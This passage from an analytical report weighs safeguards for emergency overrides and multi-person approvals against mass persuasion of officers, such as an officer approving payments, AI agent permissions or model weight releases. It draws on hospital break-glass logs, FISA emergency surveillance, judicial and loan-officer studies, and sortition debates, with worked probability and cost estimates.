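Mass persuasion could lead to more emergency overrides even if the company's officers describe every situation honestly. If months of conversations have convinced them that delays do more harm than mistakes, they will treat more situations as emergencies. Writing down measurable conditions in advance, such as a service having been down for ten minutes, leaves less room for this shift in judgment.

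### Emergency access to patient records

Doctors sometimes need a patient's record before anyone can give them permission to read it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems (2009)*, a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that getting the information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis.

US rules require hospitals to prepare for emergency overrides. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, part of the regulations under the health-privacy law HIPAA, lists an emergency access procedure among the mandatory protections for electronic health records. Organisations must have procedures for obtaining necessary health information "during an emergency" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), but each organisation decides who may use them and what counts as an emergency.

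In a typical break-glass design, a clinician gives a reason, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) made an early measurement of how this works in practice, using access logs from a hospital record system. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they had become routine. Nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

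In one month in 2006, staff at hospitals in central Norway used such an exception more than 295,000 times, and 43% of the 12,258 users did so at least once. If each review took five minutes, checking that month's uses would occupy about 150 people full time.

Rostad and Edsberg did find some informative reasons that suggested how the normal rules could cover more of what staff needed. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, Norwegian guidance from ehelse, describes one such rule, basing access on a decision to treat the particular patient instead of on the employee's job title.

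### What warnings and notices achieve

Portuguese law lets only certain specialists open reports that contain genetic information. From May 2009, a hospital in Porto showed everyone else a warning about the law and asked for a reason before letting them continue. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the authorised group up to the end of 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. These users went ahead in 55% of attempts and turned back in the rest, though some who turned back may have tried again later.

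Users most often justified these accesses by choosing a preset option for urgency, which they did 40% of the time. One of the three heaviest users chose it for 134 of 137 accesses. Those reports may have been urgent, but choosing the option took one click and there is no way to confirm the urgency from the log. People outside the authorised group made 91% of all attempts to open the reports, so the hospital may have defined the group too narrowly. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how care works.

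Australia's national record system, My Health Record, has far fewer overrides. Patients can restrict access to their records, and a clinic or pharmacy may override the restriction to deal with a serious threat to someone's health or safety. ANAO, the national audit office, found in 2019 that monthly uses of the override had grown from 80 to 205 within nine months but were still only about 0.1% of all accesses. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2% of those uses, so in the rest there was nothing to override.

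The agency that runs the system asked providers to explain every use. Some never answered. Some of the replies it did receive pointed to possible breaches of the law, and ANAO found that the agency had not passed any of these on to the privacy regulator.

That regulator's own later review, OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024), counted 6,557 uses in 2022. It surveyed clinics and pharmacies that, according to the system's logs, had used the override that year. Of the 222 that answered the question about use, 65% said nobody there had used it, and fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Every override automatically notified the agency, but most of the organisations that answered seemed not to know about their own. OAIC chose the sample partly for high privacy risk, so it may not be typical.

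The Norwegian hospitals had too many overrides for anyone to read, whereas 6,557 a year is about 18 a day, which is few enough to review. That doesn't ensure that anyone reviews them.

Requiring staff to "break the glass" (override an access restriction) for routine work increases the number of overrides. Henry (2025), in *Myth or fact?*, reports that some US health organisations require it for all patients. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises health systems to stop applying it by default to their employees' own medical records and keep it for employees who ask. The AMA's argument is efficiency, but fewer routine overrides would also make an unusual one easier to notice.

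### Surveillance before a court order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives the US government an override with a firm deadline. Normally the Attorney General approves a surveillance application, and a judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Both must consent, so this works like a panel with a 2-of-2 threshold.

In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorise electronic surveillance before the judge has decided. U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* sets four conditions:

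1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that the emergency won't allow time to get an order first.
2. The Attorney General also reasonably determines that the facts would justify an ordinary order.
3. The Attorney General or a designee tells a judge at the time of the authorisation.
4. The Attorney General applies to a judge as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.

Under the second condition, an emergency changes the timing of the judge's decision but not the standard for surveillance. An official who has come to believe the threat is urgent would still need facts about the target.

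Without an order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it sought, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. The original 1978 law, in U.S. Statutes at Large, allowed 24 hours. The longer deadline gives the government more time to prepare a proper application, but it lets unjustified surveillance run longer.

If the judge refuses, the government can ask a higher court to review the refusal. Unless it obtains an order, it can't use what it collected as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. Federal employees also can't use or disclose information about a "United States person", which includes citizens, without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

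These rules take away much of what an official could gain from a false emergency. However, the Attorney General who used the override also grants the exceptions and assesses whether the government has obeyed the restrictions. A company would do better to give those two jobs to someone other than the person who used the override.

### Comparing the safeguards

Most safeguards limit what an officer can do alone, limit how long the effect lasts, or determine who finds out. The table shows what a persuaded officer could still do under each one.

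| Safeguard | How it limits an override | What a persuaded officer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list of permitted actions | Software blocks anything not on the list | Misuse an action that is on it |
| Automatic expiry | A new permission lapses unless a panel renews it | Do lasting harm before it lapses |
| Immediate notice to people outside the chain | Someone else can cancel the action | Act while they are busy, or if they share her belief |
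| Later review by a fresh panel | The panel can reverse some actions and withdraw her authority | Complete an irreversible action first |
| Stop-only override | She can halt or delay actions but not start them | Block something useful or necessary |

A list can restrict when an override may be used or what actions it allows. Some hospital medicine cabinets let nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes a proposal to allow this only for particular medical indications. That limit could discourage casual use, but a nurse in a hurry might pick the wrong indication, much as Porto's staff could click on urgency. Restrictions on actions are easier to enforce, because software can check that a payment is under $50,000 and goes to a listed supplier,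 but not whether waiting until Monday would do harm.

The panel can write this list in advance, when nobody is under pressure. But a campaign could also try to influence the list while the panel is writing it.

An expiry date on an emergency permission works only if the officer can't renew the permission herself. It suits an AI agent that needs access to a damaged database for an hour, but it can't stop a payment, which takes only seconds to complete.

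Notifying an outsider is most useful when the action waits briefly for an objection. If the officer is compromised 10% of the time, and an outsider with an hour to cancel independently misses 20% of bad overrides, the risk through the officer falls from 10% to 2%. If the action starts at once, the outsider can only limit the damage. Under FISA, the outsider is the judge who will also decide on the application. The Australian agency received its notices automatically too, but mainly asked for explanations afterwards.

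### Why later review comes too late

Reviewers need a way to find the bad overrides among the legitimate ones. If they check a random 5% of overrides, they have a 5% chance of seeing any particular bad one. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, break-glass alerts instead automatically trigger a detailed audit, according to *VUMC warns employees about inappropriately accessing EHR systems* in Becker's Hospital Review.

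Fear of an audit may deter an employee who knows she is snooping, but not an officer who believes the emergency is real. The reviewers may agree with the officer if the same campaign has reached them, so they too should be chosen from people who are not exposed to the same influences.

Review happens only after an override, so it can't prevent the first mistake. Even if reviewers caught every bad override and removed the officer the same day, an attacker who needs only one approval would still have a 10% chance of getting it from her. A company can sometimes make the action reversible, for instance by holding an emergency payment in a separate account until the review is over, but it can't reverse the release of a model's weights. FISA's restrictions on using the information have a similar limit, because the people who listened to a conversation still know what they heard.

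Irreversible actions therefore shouldn't be on the list unless waiting could also do irreversible harm. For example, a doctor who reads an unconscious patient's record can't undo the loss of privacy, but missing an allergy warning could kill the patient.

### Overrides that can only stop or delay

If the officer can suspend the AI agent or hold a payment but can't start anything, persuading her no longer gets the attacker a wrongful approval. The risk of a wrongful approval returns to the panel's 0.1%. Suppose a wrongful payment would cost $5 million and a needless one-day delay $20,000. For each request under attack, the expected loss from the officer's 10% chance of being compromised is $500,000 with a full override and $2,000 with a stop-only override.

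Because less is at stake, the company can give more people the power to stop an action alone, which makes it easier to reach someone on a Sunday night. Having more people with this power also makes abuse more likely. If ten officers have it, and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, there is a 65% chance that at least one would stop an action at the attacker's request.

Short delays can also add up to a veto. Four compromised officers who each place a 24-hour hold, one after another, can block a payment for four days, perhaps long enough for a contract to lapse. The company could allow one hold per request and require a panel to extend it. An attacker who also controlled enough of the panel could still keep the hold in place. An attacker who made the panel hard to convene could let a dangerous agent resume running when the hold expired.

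An emergency stop can itself cause harm. Halting the signing of the internet's root zone for long enough would have caused widespread outages, and stopping a hospital's payments could interrupt its drug supplies. The company should decide beforehand what each stop would do and what must keep running during it.

Some emergency stops also remove a protection. If an officer suspends a program that checks payments for fraud, the payments it would have caught can go through. The company could hold every payment the program would have checked while it is suspended, so that switching off the check doesn't become a way to approve them.

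## The price in speed, expertise and accountability

The defences slow down every request, though few are dishonest. They can also give decisions to people who know less about the subject or who never have to answer for the results. The table lists the main effects of each defence, including some benefits.

| Defence | Speed | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvers | The slowest reply sets the pace | Can combine different skills | Each can blame the others |
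| Choosing by lot | Newcomers need time to learn | Specialists serve only by luck | Nobody serves often enough to build a record |
| Separate institutions | Distance and secrecy rules add delay | Adds outside knowledge | Each approver answers to a different employer |
| Pairing rivals | Risk of deadlock | Each knows one side well | Each has an obvious interest to defend |
| Rotation | Handovers take time | Experience leaves with each approver | A successor may expose mistakes or share the blame for them |
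| Screening | Questioning can take days | May exclude those who know most | The screener gains power over the outcome |
| Limiting shared information | Two votes take longer than one | Keeps out some useful advice | Leaves a record of each person's reasons |

### Waiting for the slowest reply

Suppose that approvers take two hours on average to consent to an honest request, and that their waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so most replies come fairly quickly and a few take very long. If three approvers receive the request together and all must consent, the first consent arrives after 40 minutes on average. The second takes another hour on average and the third another two hours, for an average total of about 3.7 hours.

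If the company asks five approvers and acts once any three have consented, the average wait is 2/5 + 2/4 + 2/3, or about 1.6 hours. Under this faster rule, only about one request in 17,000 takes more than eight hours, compared with about 5% of requests when there are three approvers and all must consent.

However, if any three of five people can approve a request, an attacker has ten possible sets of three to compromise. If each approver has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.1% when all three of three approvers must agree to about 0.9%. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, it rises from 1.1% to 4.8%.

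The company could try to recover some of this safety by letting any refusal stop the request if it arrives before the third consent. But compromised approvers can consent immediately, before anyone else has opened the file. A minimum wait of one hour would give the others a chance to object. If they refuse as quickly as they would otherwise consent, the independent risk falls from about 0.9% to 0.3%. The wait would add only about six minutes to the average honest request, because most already take longer than an hour.

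When all approvers must consent, the approval time grows more slowly than the number of approvers. Ten approvers asked at the same time would take 5.9 hours on average, compared with 3.7 for three, though the company would pay ten people to read the file. Asking three approvers one after another takes six hours. Two rounds of private voting take at least 7.3 hours, plus the discussion between rounds.

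People who are new to a subject need much longer to decide. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommends that citizens' assemblies normally meet for at least four full days. That would be reasonable for deciding whether to release a model's weights, but too long for approving a supplier's invoice.

### New judges and specialist judges

US courts assign corporate bankruptcies to judges at random, so new judges should receive much the same mix of cases as experienced ones. Iverson, Madsen and colleagues used this to estimate the effects of inexperience in *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience*. When a publicly traded company's case went to a new judge, the company spent 19% longer in bankruptcy and ran up 31% higher legal and professional fees, and its creditors recovered 21% less. The new judges already had legal experience and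 had gone through a rigorous hiring process, so these differences came from inexperience as a bankruptcy judge.

A company that keeps choosing new approvers could face similar drawbacks, but a company could also rely too heavily on specialists. An American pilot programme designated some federal judges to handle patent cases. Courts still assigned cases at random, but judges outside the programme often transferred theirs to a designated judge. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Patent Pilot Program* (2016), the designated judges finished cases faster, and parties appealed about as often as they did with other judges. MLex later reported that pilot cases reached trial 15% faster on average. Part of the difference may come from which cases the other judges chose to transfer.

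It is harder to tell whether specialists make better decisions. *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?* finds that patent holders do better before inexperienced judges, at least on infringement. Experience evidently changes judges' decisions, but patent holders and accused companies would disagree about whether it improves them. *Can There Be Too Much Specialization?* warns that if judges in a specialised court specialise further, the law becomes more likely to reflect the personal preferences of a few of them.

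Specialisation also leaves an attacker with fewer people to persuade. Suppose only ten of the company's 100 managers understand AI agents' permissions, and the company picks three approvers at random from those ten. An attacker who has compromised eight of the ten has a 47% chance that all three approvers are compromised. If the company picked from all 100 managers, the attacker would need to compromise 78 of them to have the same chance.

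Experts may still be the better choice, because honest mistakes also lead to bad approvals. Suppose an uncompromised expert wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and an uncompromised novice 20%. A campaign aimed at the small group of experts compromises 30% of them, but only 10% of the novices. If approvers err independently, the chances that all three approve a bad request are:

| | Three experts | Three novices |
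|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Campaign | 3.8% | 2.2% |

With these numbers, experts are safer overall unless more than about a third of bad requests come with a campaign. The company could also require consent from one expert and two other managers, but that would help only if the other two were willing to disagree with the expert.

### Loans that outlasted the officer

Rotation can reduce accountability as well as expertise. *Costs of Job Rotation*, by the economists Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, examines a bank in India that moved loan officers to a new post after about three years. The loans went to farmers, who had to repay them in full after one year, so an officer in her third year could predict which loans would fall due under her successor.

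The main comparison covers 29,353 loans made by officers who moved on schedule. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to default than earlier ones. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month. The paper's text gives these increases as percentages, but its regression tables show they are percentage points. When the researchers compared loans to the same farmer, the differences were 11, 14 and 32 points.

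Default here meant missing the repayment date, which happened with 63% of all the loans. Many of those farmers paid later, and the bank classed only 27% of the loans as bad debts.

Outgoing officers seem to have taken less care in choosing borrowers. Sometimes the bank delayed an officer's move, so she collected loans she had expected to hand over. These loans defaulted at least 15 percentage points more often than loans she had always expected to collect herself. Since the same officer handled both kinds from beginning to end, a poor handover can't explain the difference.

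A past default was the one thing a successor could easily check, and near the end of their terms officers became slightly less likely to lend to farmers who had one. But the farmers kept no accounts and filed no tax returns, so most of the decision depended on an officer's personal judgement, such as whether the farmer was honest and had relatives who could help in a bad year.

If a loan failed, the first officer could blame her successor for neglecting the farmer, and the successor could say the farmer had been a bad risk from the start. The bank had no records to settle the argument, so it couldn't fairly punish either of them, and both had less reason to work hard on the loan. The evidence that successors also made less effort is only suggestive.

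Hertzberg and colleagues studied a bank in Argentina that lent to companies. These companies had documents and made interest payments during the loan. A new loan officer could use the documents and payments to show what the previous officer had missed, so the prospect of rotation made officers more candid.

Judging whether an AI agent is trustworthy may depend more on familiarity with it, as judging a farmer does, than on records like a company's accounts. Suppose a manager gives an agent payment rights in her last month as an approver, and her successor then has to supervise it. If the agent later pays a fraudster, each can blame the other. The company could require her to record facts that others can check, such as which tests the agent passed. It could also keep her responsible for the agent until a fixed review date, although this would partly undo the rotation.

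### Approvers whom nobody can vote out

Voters can remove an elected official, but not someone who was chosen by lot and serves only once. Hennig, Lafont and colleagues (2023), in *Debating Sortition*, disagree about how much this matters. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting a few randomly chosen people decide for everyone else, because the rest of the public would have to defer to them blindly. She supports citizens' assemblies that help the public form its own opinion. She also argues that laws on matters such as vaccination achieve little unless people cooperate, and that a well-informed assembly doesn't persuade those who took no part in it.

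Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, are more concerned with incentives. A politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason not to favour a wealthy group too openly. Someone chosen by lot will lose the position anyway, and may do best by pleasing a group that offers well-paid jobs afterwards. Bagg, in the same debate as Lafont, raised a similar worry about giving ultimate power to a small group chosen by lot. He said that powerful interests might influence its members even more successfully than they influence politicians, because the members aren't tied to broader social groups, but he added that nobody can know for sure.

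Shorter terms give outsiders less time to cultivate members, but Landa and Pevnick think shorter terms would also give permanent staff more power. The staff would know more than the members and could delay a decision they disliked until the members left. In a company, the clerk who prepares every file would have similar power.

Landa and Pevnick also expect interested groups to try to influence public opinion whether officials are elected or drawn by lot. Elections therefore don't guarantee protection against mass persuasion, because a campaign could win over the voters who are supposed to hold officials to account. Voters may still notice bad results, which are easier to judge than policies. They could then remove the official, but that would be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

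The objection is weaker inside a company, because a manager chosen by lot still has a boss. But the boss would have few decisions to judge the manager by. If the company decides 50 large requests a year and draws three of its 100 managers for each, a manager serves 1.5 times a year on average. Members of a permanent panel would each decide all 50, which is enough to show whether one of them approves too readily.

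The company can make up for some of this by auditing the pool as a whole. Fifty decisions a year involve 150 individual judgements, and an outside auditor could check whether those judgements are getting worse even if no manager has made more than a few. Written reasons also let others assess a decision after the person who made it has left the pool for good. The OECD advises publishing an assembly's report with the evidence and briefing papers the assembly received, so readers can check whether the reasons fit the evidence.

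Another reply is to give people chosen by lot less to decide. Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* proposes, as Bagg does, that they only judge, without the other powers of an elected chamber. Landa and Pevnick respond that whoever writes the proposals can then evade their judgment. For example, under a plan for a citizens' panel that could veto one law a year, the legislature could split its programme into many small laws. A department that wanted broad powers for an AI agent could likewise ask for twenty minor permissions, so the panel should see the combined effect of related requests.

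Penalties could deter approvers from taking bribes or hiding a personal interest. Ancient lotteries often came with severe punishments for misconduct. Landa and Pevnick worry that such penalties would put people off serving, and that those who still agreed would be unusually bold or fond of attention. Compulsory service would prevent this, but they think it restricts citizens' freedom too much. A company can avoid most of the problem by making service part of a manager's job. It should not punish honest mistakes, or managers will refuse to approve anything doubtful. Penalties therefore do little about sincere persuasion, since a persuaded approver has broken no rule.

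### When to publish approvers' names

If a company announces its three approvers before they decide, a colleague may point out that one of them is married to the supplier, but an attacker also learns whom to approach. Courts face the same trade-off with jurors, so they often release the names later.

In 2013 the Boston Globe asked for the names of the jurors in Nathaniel Fujita's murder trial. The trial judge wrote to the jurors and gave the newspaper details of only the two who were willing to talk. The highest court in Massachusetts disagreed with this approach in *Commonwealth vs. Nathaniel Fujita* (Cordy, 2015). It reasoned that the public can use the names to check that a jury was impartial, so the trial court must put them on file by the end of the trial. After that, a judge may keep them secret only for a good reason, such as a risk of harm to the jurors, and not just because a juror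 wants to be left alone. Withholding names during a prominent trial is easier to justify, because outsiders might try to contact the jurors.

The federal court in Massachusetts also customarily waits until a criminal case is over before releasing jurors' names, according to Stearns's *Order on Motion of Trustees of Boston University to Intervene* (2017). NEFAC's *First Circuit* reports that an appeals court later ruled that the public could have jurors' addresses too. Releasing addresses seems to go further than accountability requires, since an address reveals nothing about how a juror decided.

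The OECD would name members of a citizens' assembly only after it finishes and only if they agree, partly to protect them from bribery and lobbying. Asking for their agreement makes sense for an advisory assembly. The Massachusetts rule seems more suitable for approvers who can let an irreversible action go ahead, because an approver with something to hide could otherwise refuse to be named.

Delaying disclosure also means the public may learn of an approver's conflict of interest only after a company has released a model's weights, when it is too late to replace the approver. The company could give the names to an outside auditor as soon as it draws them, so that the auditor can check for conflicts before the release.

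The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the names immediately, to prove later that it hasn't changed them. It would have to add a long secret number to the names first. Otherwise, an attacker could compute the fingerprint of each of the 161,700 possible panels and see which one matched.

There is little reason to keep the panel members' names secret for long after the decision. A company worried about bribery could release the names and the panel's reasons but not the individual votes.

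### Which decisions justify the costs

Suppose that using three approvers instead of one costs an extra $300 per request in delay and staff time, and that one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. If each approver has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, requiring all three to consent cuts the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 0.1%. The extra cost is worthwhile if a wrongful approval would cost more than:

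$300 / (0.001 × 0.099) = about $3 million

With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is about $3.4 million. If one message compromises either all three approvers or none of them, the two extra approvers prevent nothing, so no loss is large enough to justify the expense. A company worried about mass persuasion should therefore spend money on reducing its approvers' shared exposure before adding more approvers.

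One approver and occasional audits are usually enough for small payments and for access that the company can easily withdraw. Choosing approvers at random from the company's own managers suits larger payments, where the evidence is mostly documents and a delay of a few hours does little harm. Frequent rotation is also less disruptive for these decisions, since a new approver can check the same documents.

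Releasing a model's weights justifies a much stricter approval process, because such releases are rare and irreversible and can usually wait several weeks. The company could require consent from a panel of experts at separate institutions, hold two private votes and publish the experts' names afterwards. It would have to accept that the panel will sometimes block a safe release.

Giving an AI agent wider permissions falls in between, because the company can often start with a limited trial. One manager might let the agent make payments of up to $10,000 for a month, and a full panel could then use the results to decide whether to widen the permissions permanently. For broad questions, such as how much the company should rely on AI agents, a panel chosen by lot could advise the board without deciding for it. Landa and Pevnick prefer this use of random selection, as long as the recipients treat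 the advice as evidence and still make up their own minds.
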